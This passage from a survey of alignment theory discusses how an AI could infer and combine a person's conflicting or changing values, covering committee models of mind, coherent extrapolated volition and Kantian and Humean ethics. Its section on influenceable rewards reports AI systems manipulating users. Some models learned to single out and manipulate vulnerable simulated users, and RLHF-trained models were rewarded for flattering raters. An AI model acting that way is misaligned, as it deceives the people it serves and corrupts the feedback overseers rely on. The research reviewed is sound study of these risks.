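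Even the committee with vetoes misses some opportunities. Suppose a waiter tosses a coin to decide whether it gets a pepperoni or mushroom pizza, then offers to swap that pizza for the other one plus $10. Whichever pizza arrives, one part vetoes the swap. If both parts had agreed beforehand to accept, each topping would still have had a 50% chance, and they would also have had $10. Parts that can make binding agreements therefore have a reason to close the gaps, which supports Kosoy's hope that several agents within one person might cooperate well enough to behave as one. But it is difficult to make the agreements binding. A smoker who pays a friend to lock the cigarettes away has made such an agreement, but may later break it by trying to pick the lock.

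### Choosing the part that plans

One solution is to decide that only one part counts. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the writers in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey, describes three systems that assign values to actions. The *model-based* system predicts an action's results. The *model-free* system stores how well the action has worked before. The *Pavlovian* system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and somebody then poisons the cheese. A model-based rat that knows this stops pressing, but a model-free rat continues. The Pavlovian system can do even worse. In one experiment, animals kept running towards food that moved away as they approached, although backing off would have brought it closer.

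Muehlhauser suggests that on reflection we might reject the last two systems as "blind" and "stupid", and extrapolate only from the model-based one. This would help with the smoker if the craving is model-free and the wish to quit is model-based. But the proposal treats good planning as a sign of genuine value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, worried that love and friendship might turn out to be in the other two systems. The model-based system also has to evaluate the consequences it predicts, and its evaluations may come partly from the reactions that this proposal would discard.

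The systems may not match the everyday contrast between considered judgements and gut reactions either. In an earlier experiment, people learned that choosing one fictional group led to one shape and then a gain of points, while choosing another led to a different shape and a loss. The experimenters then switched which shape led to the gain and which to the loss. Participants changed which group they chose when asked to earn points, but their automatic preference for the first group, measured by a speeded sorting task, stayed the same. This looked like evidence that automatic reactions are model-free.

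Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, offer another explanation, which their own version of the experiment supports. Participants had come to see the first group as morally better, which is a sensible reason to keep preferring it whatever the shapes now do. In two further experiments designed to prevent this inference, automatic reactions did respond to the new information (the three experiments had 2,572 participants in total). So an AI that kept only model-based values would keep some gut reactions too, and would need another reason to prefer the smoker's considered judgement.

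### Liking, wanting and approving

Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots keep all the competing preferences and sort them by type. Like Sotala, they separate liking from wanting, and they add approving, which means judging that one should do something. They give an example of each of the eight combinations. Love involves all three, a drug that an addict no longer enjoys involves only wanting, and work often involves only approving. People like and approve of many hobbies without wanting to do them, which is why someone who loves playing the piano may never sit down to practise.

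They propose measuring liking from faces and body language, wanting from behaviour, and approving from what people say, then converting each into a reward function on a common scale. The next step is to combine the three. Say that the smoker's scores out of 100 are:

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette on the porch | 40 | 90 | 15 |
| Staying at the desk | 40 | 30 | 70 |

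An AI that follows wanting would bring the cigarette, and one that follows approving would not. Averaging the scores slightly favours the cigarette, with 48.3 against 46.7 for the desk. Kavanagh and her colleagues also consider a formula that squares how far each score falls short of 100 and adds the results, so that one very low score counts heavily. The total is 60² + 10² + 85² = 10,925 for the cigarette and 60² + 70² + 30² = 9,400 for the desk, so this formula favours staying inside.

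They don't claim that one formula is right for every case, and one of their suggestions is to ask people how they want their preferences combined. This respects the person's own view, but the answer expresses what the person approves of, so the method lets approval decide how the preferences are combined even though approval is one of the things being combined.

The list of types is also open to dispute. One reader proposed adding "deserving", because people who suffered emotional abuse as children may want to be happy but feel they don't deserve it. *The heterogeneity of human value types* points to differences between a food preference, a religious taboo and a sexual kink in the same person. Someone who keeps a taboo might refuse to break it for any number of good dinners, and no average on a common scale can represent that refusal.

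### Building one utility function from the pieces

Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal values, has developed the most detailed procedure for combining a person's preferences. He starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their own mental models with everything else held fixed, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The AI finds these preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions that should disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, which partly guards against the loaded questions that worry Kulveit. It then groups similar comparisons, extends them to new situations, and adds them up by weight.

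Preferences about preferences adjust the weights before they are added up. Suppose the smoker's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 5 and their desire for health has a weight of 4. A wish not to be ruled by cravings, with a weight of 3, reduces the desire for a cigarette to 2, so the desire for health outweighs it. If that wish had a weight of only 0.5, the desire for a cigarette would fall to 4.5 and still outweigh the desire for health.

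Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has some untidy preferences about where objects sit on the belt and a higher-level preference that only the bins should matter. The higher-level preference deletes all the untidy ones because it outweighs each of them.

Before that deletion, the example shows how the procedure fills gaps in the robot's preferences. The robot would rather an egg were further left on the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The procedure therefore gives the two groups the same average value. If everything off the belt averages 0, and the belt has four squares, each worth 1 less than the square to its left, then the squares are worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 from left to right. An egg on the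 leftmost square now counts as better than one on the floor, although the robot never preferred it there. Armstrong admits that these values are very odd. The robot's higher-level preference happens to remove them, but a person might have no such preference.

He accepts this arbitrariness because he wants an adequate answer, not an elegant one, and because he thinks a utility function is more likely than other goals to stay stable when an agent modifies itself. He acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption. One commenter concluded that once designers have chosen a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its result against. Another pointed out that people are bad at using a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and that they may not know it; such errors would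 directly affect the weights.

### Do people have values at all?

Alexey Turchin thinks the search for the right procedure rests on a mistake. In work separate from his survey with Denkenberger, he argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of people, not things people have. He compares a person to a mountain with several summits, which we could describe as one mountain, two or three, depending on how much detail we want. People's words, thoughts, feelings, actions and brain scans needn't point to the same values. He also argues, mainly from evidence in social psychology, that values predict behaviour badly.

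Turchin's best example is a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson. Seminary students on their way to give a short talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. In Turchin's account, about 10% of those in a hurry helped, compared with 63% with time to spare. The percentages match the original study, but the groups were small. One of ten students in a great hurry offered help, as did five of the eight in no hurry. Turchin leaves out the middle group, in which ten of 22 helped.

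Darley and Batson suggested that the hurried students might have failed to stop because they felt torn, rather than because they were callous, since the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. Batson and other colleagues tested this in 1978 and found that hurry reduced helping mainly among people who believed their participation was important to the research. This suggests that two values were competing, which is evidence against unity but doesn't show that the students had no values.

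Turchin also cites the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards became abusive. That experiment is much weaker evidence because archival research published in 2019 showed that the experimenters had coached the guards. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have held up better. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, about 70% of participants were willing to continue after the supposed victim first protested. But many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued as they obeyed, which is hard to explain if they didn't mind hurting people.

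The most general figure Turchin gives is a correlation of at most 0.3 between a person's traits or past behaviour and what they do in a new situation. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effect of hurry on the seminarians was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39, so the situation didn't predict behaviour very well either. Traits are much better at predicting a person's average behaviour over many occasions, and values might be too.

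This doesn't refute Turchin's claim that values are descriptions, but it does mean that he can't establish it by showing that people often act against their values. He suggests that AI safety might rely more on methods that don't need values, such as limiting what an AI can do, or on "wants" and commands. He can tell from his cat's meows whether she wants food or an open door, but working out her values would be much harder. His suggestion is good advice for many tasks, but it doesn't help an assistant whose owner says "hide my cigarettes" in the morning and "give them back" at night.

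### When one agent is a good enough description

Kulveit considers the objection that treating a person as one agent is often good enough in practice, perhaps even for alignment. Turchin partly agrees with this objection. He says a model that predicts 80% of choices is more than enough to help a company decide how many red T-shirts to make, but he wouldn't trust it to decide whether humanity should upload its minds into computers.

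Kulveit answers that people behave most like one agent within a narrow domain. Somebody who trades shares for money all day may be very consistent. Trades between money, time and friendship involve more parts of the mind, and people make them at very different rates on different occasions. The same trader may drive half an hour to save $10, which values their time at $20 an hour, and then refuse to work an extra hour for $60. Kulveit also notes that the parts would easily agree on some things, such as not dying a horrible death. A unified model should therefore work for an AI that manages someone's share portfolio or protects them from fire, but it is likely to fail for one that plans their life.

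### Agents made of agents

Nothing in the pizza example refers to human beings. A company or a market can be divided in the same way, and Kulveit expects the first human-level AI to be made up of parts to about the same degree as a human mind. The particular parts, such as a craving for nicotine, may be specific to humans, but a theory meant for any possible mind can't assume that each mind is a single agent just because the theory leaves out human psychology.

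Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that AI safety lacks good mathematics for agents composed of other agents. He wants a theory in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, is working towards a theory that would apply equally to parts of a mind, people and companies. In his hypothesis of *coalitional agency*, an agent is a group of cooperating parts. Such a group can violate expected utility theory even when every part obeys it. Suppose two equally weighted parts of a person each want the one free evening of the week, one for friends and the other for music. A maximiser that adds up their utilities will give it every week to whichever part is slightly easier to satisfy. If both are equally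 easy to satisfy, a coalition may prefer tossing a coin to giving either part the evening, because the toss is fair. That preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a random choice between two equally good options is no better than either.

A critic replied that the parts could choose a permanent leader at random, and the whole would then be an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that this would be far from the best deal they could make, and that coalitions can be stable in a way dictatorships are not. But he agreed that the hypothesis needs much more mathematics before it is a meaningful theory of agency.

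*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supplies some mathematics of this kind. It represents each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, much as Kulveit's parts "predict" what they want. The group's distribution is a weighted geometric average of its members':

P(x) is proportional to P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The result is a distribution of the same type as the members', so groups can be members of larger groups, as Kulveit wanted. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is at least as high under the group's distribution as under its own.

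Suppose the welfare a part of the smoker gets from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that part gives it. Two parts each give 70% to a walk with a friend. One gives 29.9% to a cigarette and 0.1% to the gym, and the other swaps those two numbers. With equal weights, the group they form gives about 95% to the walk. Each part's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53, so both gain by joining.

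With only two outcomes, two parts of a person can't both gain by acting as a group. The group's odds always lie between the odds of its members, so if one part leans towards smoking and the other towards not smoking, each gets less of what it wants than it would alone. An assistant could still help by suggesting a third option, such as the walk.

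## Extrapolating values that change

A person may want different things at 30 and at 80, and these two selves can't bargain with each other the way parts of a mind that exist at the same time can. An AI that helps someone for many years needs a way to decide between the earlier and later selves.

One proposal is extrapolation, which means going by what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where the results agree.

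### What people would want

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he is handed box A, he gets what he asked for but not the diamond. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would start from models of actual people and predict how their wishes would change if they:

- *knew more*, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
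- *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better, as when another week's thought would reveal a simpler way to reach a banana;
- *were more the people they wished they were*;
- *had grown up farther together*, influencing one another as people do, instead of each developing alone.

To illustrate the third change, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

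The first two changes make sense for almost any agent with beliefs and goals, including Lewis's Martian, who could also be wrong about what a box contains. The third applies only to minds that have wishes about what they are like, and the fourth needs a theory of how people develop. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's own wishes might arrive at a kind of super-infant, because the infant's mind doesn't yet contain the aim of becoming an adult. The AI would have to get that aim from somewhere else, such as the parents' wishes or a model of human development.

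Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, is closer to a theory that applies to minds in general. It asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It no longer includes the condition that people had grown up together.

### Where the results agree

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much the AI can trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, for example when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, for example when a person would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

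Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't make us eat it, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

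Yudkowsky expects much agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. He adds that when two groups hate each other, their wishes cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. This is a reasonable hope for feuds, but it doesn't help with people who know the facts, hate nobody, and still rank freedom and social cohesion differently. He also accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they could vote to exclude the other 20%.

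*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which offers the evolutionary alternative to extrapolation, repeats a claim that Yudkowsky considered his proposal obsolete almost immediately. His remark in the 2004 text is narrower. He wrote that he had confused a process for asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world, and he decided that the rules about agreement belonged mainly in the description. If they were part of the process, people might find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

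### Whether reflection settles

Even for one person, extrapolation gives a single answer only if reflection settles, and settles in the same place whatever the order of the arguments. Suppose a reader gives liberty a weight of 50 out of 100 and equality the rest. A good book for either side moves the weight 20 points toward that side if read first, but only 10 if read second, because the reader has just been persuaded by the other book. Reading the book for liberty first takes liberty's weight to 70 and then back to 60, while reading the book for equality first takes it to 30 and then up to 40. The reader considers the same arguments either way, and thinking faster would not remove the difference.

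Reflection might also never stop. Yudkowsky notes that people extrapolated far enough might become too alien for us to understand. He suggests extrapolating only until people's wishes agree, while letting their more distant selves veto a plan. But choosing where to stop then partly means choosing whose judgement to use.

"The people we wished we were" has a similar problem, because someone may wish at 20 to be braver and at 50 to be more patient. Yudkowsky sees that we can't define wisdom by asking our wiser selves, since we would already need the definition to find them. But we can ask how we would define it if we knew more and thought faster, then ask again as a self who is wiser by that definition. Repeating this avoids the circularity, but two people who start with different ideals, or one person at two ages, could still end up with different ideals.

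In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealised selves can serve as an authoritative standard, partly because of this circularity and indeterminacy. He argues that people can't forever try to approximate their idealised selves and have to create themselves, often here and now. If he is right, some questions about what a person values have no answer for an AI to discover until the person chooses.

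This damages Yudkowsky's proposal less than it first seems to, because he doesn't need an answer to every question. Where extrapolations diverge, he wants the AI to leave people's options open. His later *What I Think, If Not Why* describes combining the possible end points of the whole species' reflection and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. The two readers, for example, would both reject a society with no liberty and one with no equality. An AI could act on that, but it couldn't use their views to settle a dispute that depends on whether liberty deserves more than half the weight.

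He also proposed several safeguards. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should suspend itself, call a programmer or shut down, but it must not guess. The programmers may switch it off but not steer it, and they may try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, but not as many as sixteen. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it.

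However, the judge would have present-day values. Yudkowsky notes that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if that would be the result. A veto could therefore block moral progress as well as disaster. He leaves open whether to have one.

As another safeguard, people's extrapolated wishes could change how the extrapolation is done. That would correct many mistakes, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that different initial definitions of the process might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of them that gave people a good world to live in. This is a sensible attitude to the future, but it gives up the idea that extrapolation discovers what people's values already are.

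### The man who wants to die by a hundred

In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong describes a man who wants to die by a hundred but always wants to live another year. Suppose that at a hundred he will need treatment to go on living, and his AI has to decide whether to arrange it. The decision depends heavily on the rule the AI uses to combine his wishes.

Suppose he holds both wishes on every birthday from his 40th, and each birthday's wishes count separately. Dying at 100 would satisfy 61 long-term wishes and 60 yearly ones, for a total of 121. Living to 120 would satisfy none of the long-term wishes and 80 of the yearly ones. Living to 200 would satisfy 160 yearly wishes.

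| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow each year's wish about the next year | He always gets more treatment |
| Follow the long-term wish he had at 40 | He dies at 100, wanting another year |
| Add up satisfied wishes, if treatment works until 120 | He dies at 100 (121 against 80) |
| Add up satisfied wishes, if treatment works until 200 | He lives to 200 (160 against 121) |
| Average the satisfied wishes per birthday | He dies at 100 (1.98 against less than 1) |

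Adding up makes the answer depend on medical progress, and with long enough treatment the yearly wishes outweigh the other wish, however strong it is. Averaging avoids this but gives short lives too much influence. *Aggregating utility across time* describes a similar oddity with beliefs. A coin toss decides whether you die soon after waking or live for many years. You can improve the expected average accuracy of your future beliefs by waking up confident that you are about to die, even though the chance is only half.

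More knowledge might remove the conflict. If the man chose a hundred because he expected to be frail, he might drop the limit once he learned that treatment would keep him healthy. Or he might give less weight to the yearly wish. MacLean, in *Longevity*, argues that looking forward to another beach holiday next summer isn't the kind of interest that gives someone a reason to go on living. But the man may want more than a holiday, and his fear of dying may be as sincere as his plan.

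If both wishes survive, the AI could ask which he wants to take priority. In Armstrong's example, the man has no settled view and will adopt the view of the first philosopher he meets. Professor R. T. Long would persuade him to follow the long-term wish, and Paul Kurtz the short-term one. The AI runs his diary and has to send him to one of them, after which he will never change his mind.

The AI could tell him all this and let him choose, which would be more honest, but he may have no view about that choice either, or his answer may depend on how the question is worded. The AI can't leave his options open when he is a hundred, because treatment would rule out dying by that age and refusing it would rule out every other option.

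### When the AI can change the person

The diary gives the AI power over the preferences it is supposed to learn. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an agent that is still learning its values already has some values, and may therefore manipulate what it learns. He described an "indifferent" agent with no motive to do this.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a broader problem. Their AI knows everything about how a person's preferences change, and they ask which preferences it should serve. The setting has five parts:

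- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, including anything that affects their judgement, such as beliefs and moods;
- A, the AI's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a in states s and θ leads to s′ and θ′;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ.

A change in what someone wants need not count as a change in θ. For example, *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose.

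In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his ordinary views. These are his judgements of each action:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary views and the AI acts five times. If Bob's view at each moment counts, converting him scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, and leaving him alone scores 5 × 10 = 50. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

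| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him (300 against 50) |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to everything | Converts him (500 against 50) |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone (50 against −500) |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone |
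| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his views develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next action only | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone |

The first two reward the AI for changing Bob. Going by his initial judgement seems safer, but if Bob were a believer when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him a believer.

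Ignoring a person's later preferences doesn't even stop the AI from changing them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He comes to hate being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial solution. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile from the third action onwards, so an AI that looked only two actions ahead would leave him alone. But clickbait gets attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted AI would choose it even if a far-sighted one might not.

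A defender of real-time reward could say that the believer's satisfaction outweighs ordinary Bob's horror if the numbers are right, but that requires the two Bobs' numbers to be comparable. Carroll and colleagues also point out that ordinary Bob could strengthen his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, and Bob the believer could then raise his own score in reply.

The paper's most important example for mind-general theories uses the same numbers as Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her every time. Many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but no objective that uses only the mathematical structure can treat the two cases differently.

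Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller model could record that Diana hired the trainer, or that the theories are false. Designers would still have to decide which of these facts make an influence acceptable, and for that they would need to know something about exercise, tiredness and conspiracy theories.

### Evidence from people who use chatbots

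Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. They compare standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. An AI trained this way could earn a better rating by improving its answer or by flattering the rater.

Later experiments support the concern. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues, including Carroll, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

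Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 real people the same year. After reading or receiving flattering AI advice about a personal conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the model again, so training a model on those ratings would reward it for influencing people in this way.

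Larger changes of opinion can last for weeks. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom on 707 political issues. A month later, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Some of this change could be the kind that extrapolation is meant to predict, because people learned facts. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

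These studies measured opinions and intentions, which can change while a person's deeper values stay the same. Repeated ratings can also disagree when nothing has changed, as with the chatbot raters who scored the same greeting differently. In a study reported in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential for distortion, but users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential for it. The researchers assessed only this risk and didn't follow the users to see whether their values changed.

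### Changes that people welcome

People often want their values to change, so an AI that avoided all such influence by preserving their values as they are could work against what they want. People go to therapy to stop caring what a parent thinks, or take a course hoping to love music that bores them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot serves those preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

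Yudkowsky makes the same point about humanity. He expects later generations to condemn something that seems as normal to us as slavery once seemed. An AI that had preserved the values of 1800 would have prevented people from condemning slavery. ParetoUD is also too cautious here. It forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, because tired Diana objects.

Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent what people think about being changed, so they suggest letting reward functions also score moves from one cognitive state to another. Ordinary Bob could then reject conversion itself, and Diana could approve of becoming energetic even while she dislikes the nudge. But this might give the person who exists now too much power over the one who comes later. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes people who come to strongly resent their past selves' preferences, which still constrain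 them. It suggests that a person might agree to freeze their preferences under the partial guidance of an AI. That guidance could affect whether they agree.

The problem can also arise in artificial agents. Miller and Yampolskiy argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that a rational artificial agent could know that it will disagree with its future self's choices, and might try to constrain that self. A theory for any possible mind therefore needs to allow for changing values.

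A better test of a change may be whether the person asked for it, had accurate information, and could still reverse it. Designers could state this test for any mind, but they would need psychology to apply it to a human. Diana will be tired again tomorrow and can then compare an evening of exercise with an evening on her phone. Bob may find it harder to go back, because a believer in a conspiracy theory can treat evidence against it as part of the conspiracy.

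## Moral theories addressed to every rational agent

Carroll and colleagues could not distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by the structure of their preferences, so the difference had to come from facts about exercise and conspiracy theories. Some philosophers have hoped to find a standard in reason itself. If reason alone shows that deceiving Bob is wrong, anyone who can reason is committed to that conclusion, and nobody needs a theory of human psychology to reach it.

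### Kant's law for all rational beings

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that the command not to lie binds every rational being, not only humans, and that moral philosophy does not depend on knowledge of human nature. Kant calls a rule like "Stop smoking if you want a long life" a hypothetical imperative, because it gives no reason to someone who doesn't care how long they live. A *categorical* imperative would bind people whatever they want, so its content can't come from their wants. Kant thinks that leaves only the idea of a law for everyone, so the imperative is to act only on a rule that you can at the same time will as a universal law.

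In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get money by making one. So he can't consistently make such a promise and also will that everyone in need do the same.

The example depends on some facts about people, such as that they remember broken promises and can hide their intentions. In a late work, Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud. They could hardly make a false promise, so they would have little use for a rule against it. Kant accepts that applying the moral law to humans takes knowledge of humans, and claims only that the law itself doesn't rest on that knowledge. But he still has to show why a rational being must accept the law.

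### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show this in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starting from the bare fact that someone acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he thought that rational agents necessarily make certain claims, and that these claims justify universal human rights. Put in the first person, the argument runs:

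1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought not to take them away.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents therefore have the same right.

"Good" in step 2 needn't mean morally good. A burglar regards getting the jewels as good, because otherwise he wouldn't try to steal them. Yet the argument is supposed to commit him to respecting the householder's freedom and well-being. Gewirth calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, and Bauhn explains that it combines the features common to all action with a requirement of consistency.

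Many critics reject step 5, where Gewirth, in the summary that Toddington quotes, moves from an evaluative judgement to a "deontic" one about what others owe the agent. He argues that if I deny the right, I accept that others may take my freedom, which contradicts step 4. But a chess player can think both "I must keep my queen" and "my opponent may take it" without contradiction, because the first thought is about what the player needs and the second is about what the rules permit. Freedom matters to every purpose, not just to one game, but this greater need doesn't amount to a right. If step 5 fails, we can conclude only that each of the other agents needs freedom too.

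Someone could also accept step 5 and reject step 6 by claiming rights because of their exceptional intelligence. Gewirth has a good answer. This person would have to say that they would have no rights if they were less intelligent, but as an agent they would still have to claim rights.

R. M. Hare's essay "Do Agents Have to be Moralists?" appeared in *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, a volume of criticism with Gewirth's replies. Beyleveld (1991) reconstructed Gewirth's argument in detail and blamed the resistance to it on misunderstandings of its method.

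### Korsgaard and the unified self

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) that a movement is a person's action when it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force working on or in them. If a smoker goes out to the porch simply because a craving moves them, they haven't fully acted.

People aren't automatically whole in this sense. In a passage that *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* quotes, Korsgaard says that the need to make choices forces us to identify with some unifying way of choosing. The smoker, for example, has to choose because one body can't both go to the porch and stay at the desk. Since an agent has to achieve unity, a divided mind like the one Kulveit describes isn't a counterexample to her theory.

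Korsgaard then argues that only a principle can unify an agent. If the smoker follows whichever impulse is strongest at each moment, without committing to anything beyond that moment, nothing distinguishes the smoker from the series of impulses. To be the one who chooses, the smoker needs a rule that would also apply next time. Korsgaard takes this requirement to be the core of Kant's categorical imperative.

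*Practical reason and the unity of agency* questions this step and also asks how bad action is possible. If obeying the moral law is part of what makes something an action, then a murder seems not to be an action, so nobody committed it. Korsgaard answers that a bad action is defective but still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house.

A more serious problem is that many rules would unify an agent. "I smoke on the porch whenever I feel like it" applies to every occasion, and so does "I take what I want from anyone weaker". To rule out the second, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so one person's reasons must count for other people too. The need for unity doesn't establish this further claim.

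David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone might not care whether they qualify as an agent. They could be content to be a "shmagent", someone who does much the same things without trying to constitute themselves as an agent. Korsgaard can reply that humans cannot avoid acting, but it is less clear that every possible mind must aim at unity.

### Which minds the arguments reach

The arguments require more than a mind that pursues goals:

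| Feature | Where the arguments use it | A mind that might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes it regards as good | Gewirth's steps 1 and 2 | A chess program that picks winning moves but makes no judgement about winning |
| Reflection on its own reasons | Kant's test of rules, Korsgaard's account of choice | An infant or a dog |
| Unity, or at least the aim of it | Korsgaard's account of action | A committee whose members only veto one another |
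| A view of itself as one agent among others | Kant's universal law, Gewirth's steps 6 and 7 | A creature that has never met another agent |
| Needs that others could frustrate | Gewirth's step 5 | A being that nobody can harm or obstruct |

These features aren't unique to humans, since Lewis's hydraulic Martian could have them all, but not every mind has them. A Kantian can correctly reply that the arguments were meant only for rational agents, but such arguments can't explain what an infant or a dog values.

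### Hume, Street and Caligula

David Hume denied in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone could determine what someone should want. He thought a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false in the way a belief can. We can criticise a desire for resting on a mistaken belief, or a person for choosing means that won't work. But Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

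Sharon Street has developed this view into what she calls Humean constructivism. On the definition quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, X is a reason for an agent to do Y if the judgement that it is "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. An agent can therefore be wrong about what they have reason to do. If someone thinks that a person's belonging to another group is a reason to treat that person worse, but would drop the idea after comparing it with their other values, they are mistaken by their own standards.

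According to Walden, the disagreement with Korsgaard is about whether practical reasoning "as such" commits anyone to anything substantive. The test case is an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people for fun, knows all the relevant facts, and has no conflicting values. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) sets out three positions on this case. Kantians think such an agent is impossible. Humeans think he is possible and could have a reason to torture. Realists, who believe that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes, think he is possible but would be acting wrongly.

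The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin found the Humean verdict so repugnant that he favoured realism. A Humean can answer that our own values still give us every reason to stop Caligula, and that real torturers usually care about other things that conflict with their cruelty. The verdict is still repugnant, because we have no argument that Caligula has to accept, but wanting such an argument isn't evidence that one exists.

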